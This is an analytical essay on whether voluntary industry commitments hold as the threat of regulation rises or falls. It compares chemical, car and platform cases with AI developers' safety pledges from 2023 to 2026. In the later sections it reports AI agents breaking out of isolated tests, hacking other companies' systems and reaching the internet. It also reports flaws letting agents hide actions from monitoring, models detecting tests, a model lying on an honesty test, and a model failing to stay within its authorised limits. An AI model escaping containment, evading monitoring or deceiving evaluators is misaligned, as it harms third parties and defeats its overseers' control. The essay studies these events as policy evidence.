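Schemes did better if they operated under a credible threat of regulation or alongside other policies such as taxes. Of these schemes, 34 per cent achieved at least a middling score on every measure for which there was information, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts.

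The count is weaker evidence than it looks because it combines schemes under threat with schemes that had other policies to help them, so it does not isolate the effect of the threat. The comparison group includes schemes for which the RSPB had no information about threats. Fewer than a fifth of the schemes had enough data for a score on all three measures. The RSPB was also arguing against the government's last-resort rule at the time. The figures describe each scheme as a whole, so they do not show whether any scheme got worse when a threat receded. At most, they make it less likely that the carmakers and food companies were exceptions.

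### When the law arrives

A threat also ends when a government carries it out. The European Union's code on disinformation is a recent example, and companies responded quite differently from the carmakers.

Online platforms first signed the disinformation code in 2018 and accepted a longer version in 2022, which covers matters such as political advertising, fake accounts and fact-checking. In the same year the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Platforms that break the act can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. On 1 July 2025 the code became a formal code of conduct under the act. Platforms may still decline to sign it, but independent auditors must now check each year whether the largest signatories keep their commitments.

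Some companies retreated before this happened. Twitter, now called X, left the code in May 2023, a clear case of exit. In January 2025 Google told the European Commission that it would not build fact-checking into its search results or YouTube, and that it would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments before the code came under the act. This is dilution even though the code's text did not change, because signatories choose which commitments to accept and can drop some while remaining members.

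The law was already in force, so these companies were not responding to a lower chance of legislation. Signing the code could no longer avert the law, which removed one of the main reasons for promising more than the law required. The promises were also becoming riskier, because an auditor would now review them. A company that had never been sure it could keep a commitment had good reason to drop it while it was still free to do so. The code kept some value, because following it can help a platform show that it is reducing risks as the act requires.

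Another possible explanation is political. X had a new owner who objected to much of the code. By January 2025 the incoming American administration was openly hostile to European rules for platforms, and companies may have expected the Commission to enforce them less firmly. If so, this would be a more familiar case of a fading threat, although the threat was enforcement of an existing law.

The carmakers cut emissions faster as their law approached, and they may have acted differently from the platforms because of what each law required. A carmaker that cut emissions early was preparing for a limit it would soon have to meet. The Digital Services Act does not specifically require fact-checking, so a platform that paid for it could not be sure that this would help meet its legal duties.

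## What AI developers promised in 2023 and 2024

The leading American AI developers made their first joint safety promises to the White House in July 2023, while it was openly preparing rules for them. Over the next year, legislation became more likely in Washington, Brussels and California, and the developers made more promises. These two years are therefore mainly a test of whether the threat of regulation prompts firms to make promises. They also show that some of those promises required little of the firms.

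### Eight promises at the White House

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice the industry calls red-teaming. They would share information about risks, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They would help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and report what their models could and could not do. They would also study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

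The commitments about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. A company that released a model only as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, had no obligations under these commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

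Unlike the German government with its energy tax, the White House did not offer to drop a law in return for the promises. It called them only a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. If no law ever came, the promises had no end date, but a company that had signed in the hope of avoiding a law would lose its reason to comply once one no longer seemed likely.

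Officials admitted that they had no means of enforcing the promises, according to *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* (Diamond, 2023). Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who managed the talks, called the promises a bridge to where the country needed to go. He said the technology industry had made a mistake a decade earlier by warding off oversight. The commitments did not specify who would audit the companies (Fortune, 2023).

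In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum helped its members keep their promise to the White House to create or join a body for sharing safety standards.

### Frameworks and the Seoul deadline

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set out safety levels modelled on those of biological laboratories. In such a framework, a company promises to protect a model's weights better and restrict its use before release if tests show that the model could, for instance, help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, but as of September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* counted only four companies with a framework.

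Most of the other companies wrote their frameworks because of a promise they made in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to publish frameworks before the next AI summit, in France. The group included Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu from China. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each signatory to define thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

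This promise was much stronger than anything in the White House text, but each company chose its own thresholds and could later change its approach if it published its reasons. The Seoul text repeated the White House list as "current best practices", so within a year the earlier promises had become a baseline.

Four more companies joined later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, keeps an updated review of published frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). By December 2025, the review counted twelve, ten of them from the original sixteen signatories. IBM and Samsung had each published a related document, but METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* did not count either as a framework for severe risks.

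Many companies published their frameworks just in time for the Paris summit of February 2025. Wildeford lists new ones from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. By then California's governor had vetoed the main American bill. The public deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish even though the threat of American law had weakened, perhaps because publishing a document takes little effort and European law was still coming.

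### The laws that companies could expect

The first threat of regulation came from the White House, whose July 2023 fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), announced that an executive order was in preparation and that the administration would pursue legislation. President Biden signed the order on 30 October. It required developers of the largest new models to report on their training and safety tests to the government, but it did not forbid them to release a dangerous model. A later president could also revoke it without Congress, as President Trump did in January 2025. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

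A European law was more likely. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, and by autumn 2023 negotiators were arguing over general-purpose models such as GPT-4. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for these models instead of binding rules. The deal reached in December 2023 still included binding duties, and EU ministers gave the act final approval on the day of the Seoul announcement.

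In terms of the ten-firm example, a voluntary code could no longer lower the chance of this law. It could still help a company prepare to comply, and companies could still try to influence the law's details. Google asked in 2021 for the act to exclude open-source software, and Yew and Judge (2025) report in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that the final text exempts it, with exceptions.

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have made something like a safety framework compulsory for developers of the most expensive models. They would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

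For a company that already had a framework, much of the bill's burden was losing the freedom to rewrite that framework and having to answer to a court. That burden may still have been serious. Anthropic argued that the science of testing models was too young for detailed law, though after amendments it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, lobbied for exceptions for open-source models.

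Until August 2024, AI companies promised more as laws became more likely, which is what the theory predicts. But public attention to AI had also surged since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and governments had begun holding summits where a company would have looked bad if it refused to sign. Companies therefore had both legal and reputational reasons to make promises, and it is impossible to tell from the timing how much each contributed.

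### What the promises cost

Several of the White House commitments described what companies were already doing. Diamond reports that officials conceded this and that most of the companies already tested their models internally. The law firm Slaughter and May observed that several also published some information about their models, and asked whether the commitments would make them reveal more than they wanted to. The promise to address society's greatest challenges probably required the least change, since a company hoping to sell AI to hospitals would work on medicine anyway.

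Outside testing was a real addition because it can delay a release while competitors press ahead. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let outsiders test their systems before release. But in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

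Internal testing can also suffer when a company hurries. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o through in a week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news report from the first anniversary of the commitments. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch.

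Developers have their own reason to pay the yearly cost of protecting model weights, which are among their most valuable trade secrets. They have less reason to pay for extra security that would protect other people. If criminals stole a model and used it to attack hospitals, most of the harm would fall on people who had no say in how much the developer spent on security.

The Seoul promise cost companies little at first, since they only had to pay some staff to write a framework and run tests. It could cost them an enormous amount later, but only if a valuable model crossed a threshold, the safeguards failed and they had to give the model up. Yew and Judge quote Anthropic's assurance in 2023 that its policy "will not alter current uses of Claude", its AI model. A company's signature is therefore weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice. As in Glachant's model, that depends on the threat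 the company faces when it has to make the sacrifice.

Most of these costs also recur, because a developer has to test every new model. Some tools and security systems carry over, but the developer can still save time by testing the next model less thoroughly. AI commitments should therefore weaken faster than commitments the chemical industry met by investing in equipment.

### Scoring the companies

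Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether the sixteen companies had kept their promises to the White House. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had an insider-threat programme. They answered these from information each company had published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks, journalism and outside research.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, while Apple scored 13. Average scores varied widely between commitments.

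| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

(The study's abstract gives 17 per cent for protecting model weights, apparently because it counts Palantir as zero. The detailed results give Palantir full marks.)

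Cost alone does not explain the scores. Protecting weights and red-teaming are expensive and scored badly, but rewards for reporting flaws also scored badly, and a large company could easily afford them. The high score for marking content is inflated, because companies that made no image or audio models automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged about 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

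The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group averaged 45 per cent, a gap similar to the one between early and late joiners among American electricity companies. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better, which is plausible because the White House had negotiated the text with those companies. Some later signatories did little model development, so a promise to protect model weights was less relevant to them.

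Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher still, averaging 74 per cent against 41 per cent for the other companies. Membership helped a company earn a point for sharing information about risks, but that point added only about 3 percentage points to its score. The Forum's members were also the largest developers, with the most staff to test models and write reports, so the gap does not show that joining improved their conduct.

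### Why a low score does not prove a broken promise

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company could have excellent protection against theft by its own staff, never mention it publicly and score zero on that question. It might have good reason to say nothing, since a detailed description of its defences could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that, because at least one company had published evidence on each security question, others could probably say more without putting themselves at risk.

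The scores can also be too generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct seemed to contradict them.

Such vague promises were hard to judge. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers before discussing the rest. They would have agreed on about half by guessing at random, so small differences between companies' scores mean little.

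A high score doesn't show that a promise changed anything, either. The researchers looked for actions taken since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before the first companies signed, and they had no earlier scores for comparison. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) summarises a review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on red-teaming and watermarks but also could not tell what the commitments had changed.

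Transformer's report was harsher on some points. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid people to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. He also said OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for rewarding such reports. OpenAI may have improved its scheme by then, or Wang and colleagues may have applied a looser standard.

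### Grading the frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to judge, because anyone can check whether the document exists and what it contains. The Midas Project (2025), a campaign group, concluded that most signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept it.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, later graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. Even a company that matched the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score only 54 per cent. These scores are much lower than the White House scores, but the two studies used very different tests. Stelling and colleagues took their standard from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades, and they say that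 low scores may be natural for such a young field.

Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, but their results still matter for the strongest Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe". Under the Seoul text, it should be possible to assess whether a company has crossed a threshold. If a threshold is too vague to assess, outsiders cannot show that a company broke its promise to stop.

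METR found that four of the twelve frameworks, those of Naver, Cohere, Amazon and xAI, contained no conditions for halting development, although all four companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

### How AI differs from chemicals

AI has far fewer companies to coordinate than the chemical industry. The Australian chemical council had about ninety members and its American counterpart more than a hundred, while sixteen companies signed the White House commitments and six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. Each AI company could watch the others fairly easily, and one conspicuous failure might well have led to a law binding them all, which should make free riding harder.

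But the rewards for cheating may be larger in AI. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which careful companies lose ground to those that move faster and spend less on safety. A paint manufacturer that skimps on maintenance saves some money, whereas an AI developer that skips a month of testing might permanently win customers from its rivals.

It is less clear how far AI companies share a reputation. After Bhopal, people distrusted chemical plants in general, and an AI disaster would probably have a similar effect. But after a smaller failure, users know which company made the chatbot that embarrassed them and can switch to a rival. A company might therefore worry much more about its own mistakes than about the industry's standards.

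Outsiders also had much less evidence, since AI safety in 2024 had no public record comparable to the toxic-release reports of American chemical plants. Britain's institute tested models, but Yew and Judge note that it often did not publish its results or disclose whether companies had acted on them. The chemical associations could expel members, though they rarely did, but the governments had made no provision for expelling a signatory from either set of AI commitments.

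### A path to law or a way around it

Wildeford argues that voluntary practices often become the basis for law. Airlines adopted safety practices through their industry associations before regulators required similar ones. Companies can find out which rules work while mistakes are still easy to correct, and legislators can then base a law on that experience.

Voluntary practice may also have legal force before any legislature acts. Courts deciding whether a company was negligent often ask what other companies in the field normally do. If most developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a developer that does not may find it harder to defend itself in court after an attack.

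Yew and Judge think that safety practices can also help companies avoid binding law. They describe a circular argument in which companies say their tests are rigorous enough to justify self-governance, but that the science of testing is too young for strict legislation. Research on better tests then makes the voluntary system look more credible while binding rules are delayed further. They do not claim that the tests are useless, or that companies adopt them only to avoid legislation.

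The chemical association did something similar when it promoted a right-to-know code while resisting a law on safety data sheets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which eventually supported much of SB 1047. The argument that the science is young may also be sincere. Wildeford similarly argues that good rules are hard to write in advance, though he does not defend relying on voluntary promises for long. He warns that companies can withdraw from them whenever they like, and that AI may improve too fast for the slow route that aviation took.

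SB 1047 gives some support to both sides. The safety protocols it would have required resembled frameworks that companies had already written, which suggests that voluntary practice helped make the bill possible. Opponents could also cite existing commitments and immature science as reasons to wait, though there is no good evidence that these arguments decided the veto.

European and Californian laws now refer to these frameworks, so voluntary practice did not permanently prevent legislation. But it may have shaped the legal requirements. If a statute requires a company to follow its own framework, the company still decides much of what it must do.

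## How AI commitments changed as pressure shifted in 2025 and 2026

AI developers made most of their safety promises while laws were becoming more likely. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, and his administration then spent more than a year trying to stop states from regulating AI. If companies had been keeping their promises because of the threat of law, those promises should have weakened during this period and stayed weak until the threat returned. Several did weaken, but in the summer of 2026, with the White House still opposed to binding rules, some of the same companies paused training, held back a model and asked for regulation.

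### Washington against the states

The administration abandoned plans for a federal law and also tried to keep the states from passing their own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of rules for the most advanced AI, traces these attempts. Congress had discussed and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws before the administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan complained of "red tape and onerous regulation" and recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules before giving the state money. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

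A moratorium on state AI laws would have helped AI companies more than the defeat of any single bill. When a federal bill fails, fifty state legislatures can still regulate them. Pre-emption, in which national law displaces state law, would remove much of that risk.

The White House also intervened in individual states. In February 2026 it wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A Republican had written the bill, and a House committee had approved it without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate. This gave companies a clear signal that regulation had become less likely.

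In March 2026 the administration sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. It proposed overriding state laws but did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. Governments elsewhere were also talking less about safety. The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 called it the AI Action Summit, and Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

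California and New York nevertheless passed laws on advanced AI in 2025. CSIS observes that the strictest state bills failed, while milder ones that resembled existing company practice became law. So the threat of regulation weakened in Washington in 2025, but some states carried out a mild version of it.

### Looser promises and late reports

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A new clause allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

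Under the clause, OpenAI will maintain certain safeguards as long as its rivals do, which makes the assurance problem part of company policy. The clause has no effect until OpenAI uses it. But if every developer had one, a release by the least careful developer could allow all the others to relax their safeguards.

In the same revision, OpenAI added reports on how well its safeguards work and named new dangers to study, such as a model that hides its abilities during tests. But it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk.

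In spring 2025, AI companies published some safety reports late and others not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card, a document on the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. Google described the early release as experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a safety report, explaining that the model was not a frontier model. Both explanations depended on the companies' own definitions of "experimental" and "frontier."

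Google DeepMind's framework, however, became broader. In February 2025 the company added recommended security levels for dangerous models and a plan for handling models that might deceive their overseers. In September it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Someone who read only the frameworks could reasonably have concluded that Google was becoming more careful.

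The best evidence on conduct comes from a critic, Gallagher, who wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, which monitors changes to company policies. In one of the clearer cases, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a fuller safety framework in August 2025, six months after its own deadline. It pledged not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time on that test. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a bigger danger when it can act on its own, as coding models do.

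Two more disputes arose in February 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as having high capability in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. By Gallagher's reading, this should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing its own goals. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. The company said the wording was ambiguous and the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

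Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent on the same test. Google had promised new evaluations after any material increase in performance. It first said that its evaluation of the older model covered the update, and later said that it had run additional tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the public had been using this newer model all along, which is plausible but unproven.

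None of these companies gave up its framework, so none of the cases counts as exit. OpenAI's clause is conditional dilution. The other cases are disputed non-compliance, and they are hard to settle because nobody outside the companies had the authority to interpret the rules.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had contained the plainest promise of any company, which was to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

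The new policy also committed Anthropic to publishing risk reports and a roadmap of its planned safety work, so outsiders may learn more than before about how it assesses its models. Whether the change counts as dilution depends on whether these reports are worth as much as a promise to stop. That seems unlikely, because a company can report a danger accurately and carry on.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. Finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. He does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

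Karnofsky's argument is serious. Responsible Care's self-assessment forms had a similar weakness, because the people who filled them in gained nothing from admitting failure. But Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold, instead of relieving the pressure on its testers by making their findings matter less.

Anthropic had endorsed California's new law. Shortly before it took effect, the company published a separate and much thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet the law's requirements. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The detailed policy therefore remained voluntary, and Anthropic could rewrite it two months later without changing its legal obligations.

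Some online platforms had similarly cut back their promises before auditors began to check compliance with the European disinformation code. A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic revises its detailed policy often and did not want each experiment to become a legal duty.

### Mythos changes the mood

In April 2026, two months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic withheld a valuable model called Mythos from most customers. The model could reportedly find thousands of security flaws in major operating systems on its own.

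In response to Mythos, the White House considered, for the first time under this administration, whether the government should review the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said officials were studying an executive order requiring companies to prove such models safe. The order issued in June made the review voluntary. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let a federal testing centre examine their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had.

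On 12 June the government also used its existing export powers to bar people who were not American citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Officials who opposed new AI laws were thus still willing to give orders to an AI company.

Anthropic restricted Mythos before the administration considered compulsory review, which doesn't fit well with the idea that threats produce restraint. Anthropic may have expected trouble if it released the model freely, but the restriction can be explained without assuming so, because a tool that finds flaws in everyone's software could obviously do enormous damage.

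In Congress, the most prominent proposals combined new duties with protection from state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. More than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze of this kind and warned that the industry would use it to get state measures struck down in court.

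### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be in an isolated security test. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August OpenAI announced it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

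A further failure followed in September, when an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents succeeded, finding unknown software flaws, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to its statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

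Outsiders could check only some of this. METR and a second evaluator, Redwood Research, had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026).

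These pauses were different from the one Anthropic had promised and then dropped. Pausing briefly to fix a problem is responsible, but it does not show that a company would give up a model it could not fix. OpenAI's decision about its next model is better evidence of sacrifice. In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

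The companies were also asking for more supervision. On 9 September OpenAI called for compulsory national regulation. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to let outside evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

The president was unmoved, and Axios reported that he thought a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged in mid-September that the window for Congress to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", although a few senators were trying. Other parts of the federal government still applied pressure. Republican Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection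 and competition law, was investigating several AI developers.

### The White House accord

On 29 September the president signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. (He had ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".) Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the four layers of control the companies accepted. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team is to check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator is to check it again. An independent board committee is to receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

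The president called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It establishes no common auditor or standard testing method, and none of its four layers commits a company to stop training or withhold a model. This makes it much weaker on paper than the commitment companies made in Seoul. On oversight, it asks for more than the White House commitments of 2023, which did not specify who would audit the companies or involve their boards.

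The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), sees the accord as a step away from the June order. Both are voluntary, but under the June order government officials examine the models, whereas under the accord a company hires its own auditor. Even an auditor with full access to a model may misjudge it, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, as Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

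Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were among those who attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although both companies had signed the 2023 commitments. The accord may still affect both companies. Another law firm, Arnold & Porter, notes in *What’s In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments can influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never made them.

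For two months the accord had no published deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and the White House announced some deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. It is to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same date. At the start of December the signatories had therefore produced a timetable that outsiders could check, but the first deadline had not arrived. Some of the work, including METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI, began before the accord, so the accord will not deserve credit for every later audit.

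### The election

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

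The new majorities make investigation much more likely than legislation. From January 2027 Democrats will be able to summon executives and demand documents. Their committee leaders in the House have already asked five developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Trahan has been rewriting her bill with Obernolte so that it would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one, but he has not agreed to the changes.

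But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules* therefore warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. The threat of legislation is stronger than it was in early 2026, but a company could still reasonably expect no general federal law for two years.

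### Comparing the dates

The table sets changes in federal pressure beside what the companies did in the same months.

| | Federal pressure | Company conduct |
|---|---|---|
| January–April 2025 | Trump revokes the 2023 order | Several developers publish frameworks; OpenAI adds its clause on rivals; some safety reports are late or missing |
| July–September 2025 | Congress has dropped the moratorium on state laws; the Action Plan discourages them | xAI releases a model above its own limit; Google DeepMind broadens its framework |
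| December 2025 | The president orders legal challenges to state laws | Anthropic prepares a thinner policy for California's law |
| February–March 2026 | The White House opposes Utah's bill and asks Congress to override state laws | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause; critics dispute compliance by OpenAI and Google |
| April–June 2026 | Officials consider compulsory review, then make it voluntary; they restrict foreign access to two models | Anthropic restricts Mythos; three more developers agree to government testing |
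| July–September 2026 | Trump rejects guardrails; a senator and the FTC investigate | Developers pause training, shelve a release and ask for regulation; six companies sign the accord |
| October–December 2026 | Democrats win Congress and promise investigations | OpenAI resumes training; signatories accept deadlines |

The two columns mostly fit the theory until March 2026, because companies loosened their promises while federal pressure was falling. They fit badly after that, because companies were most cautious between July and September, when the president was openly hostile to regulation and Congress was about to leave Washington.

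### Accidents and pauses

The companies' own security failures best explain the pauses. If these failures were the cause, a company should pause soon after its systems fail, fix the fault and resume. OpenAI did this in September, when it fixed the problems its tests had found and resumed training within two weeks. The accord also fits this explanation, because its signatories promised to prevent unauthorised hacking shortly after two of them had disclosed such hacking.

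Incidents do not explain why AI companies weakened their promises in 2025, except that nothing alarming enough had happened to stop them. Incidents also give a company little reason to ask for a law, because if its only problem is a badly isolated training system, it can fix that itself.

A security failure is also hard to separate from the legal trouble it causes. Breaking into another company's computers was illegal long before anyone proposed an AI law, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI may have paused because it feared lawsuits or prosecution. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a new Justice Department group that will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and advise on laws that promote the technology "without burdensome regulation". An administration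 can therefore give companies reason to fear existing laws even while making new ones unlikely.

### Competition and expensive promises

The companies said they loosened their promises because of competition. OpenAI's clause refers to other developers, and Kaplan and Karnofsky both described the danger of slowing down alone. Companies can be wrong about their own motives, and competition is a convenient excuse, but others predicted this outcome before the politics changed. In July 2024, while California's SB 1047 was still pending and the Biden order was in force, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They based this on the cost of training models and the demands of investors, not on who would win an election.

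Competition was already fierce in 2023, when the companies made their promises, but the promises demanded little then because no model was close to triggering the stricter requirements. By February 2026, OpenAI had a model that it rated as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Anthropic was worried about what would happen if its models crossed a threshold. On this account, promises fail when models become capable enough to make them hard to keep, whatever is happening in Washington. This explains the timing of Anthropic's decision at least as well as the federal threat does.

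Competition is a much weaker explanation for why a leading developer would stop training or shelve a model. A short pause may do the developer little harm, particularly if a rival is pausing too, but a cancelled release is harder to explain. Competition explains the requests for regulation rather well, because a company that wants to be careful but fears losing customers should welcome a law that makes its rivals equally careful.

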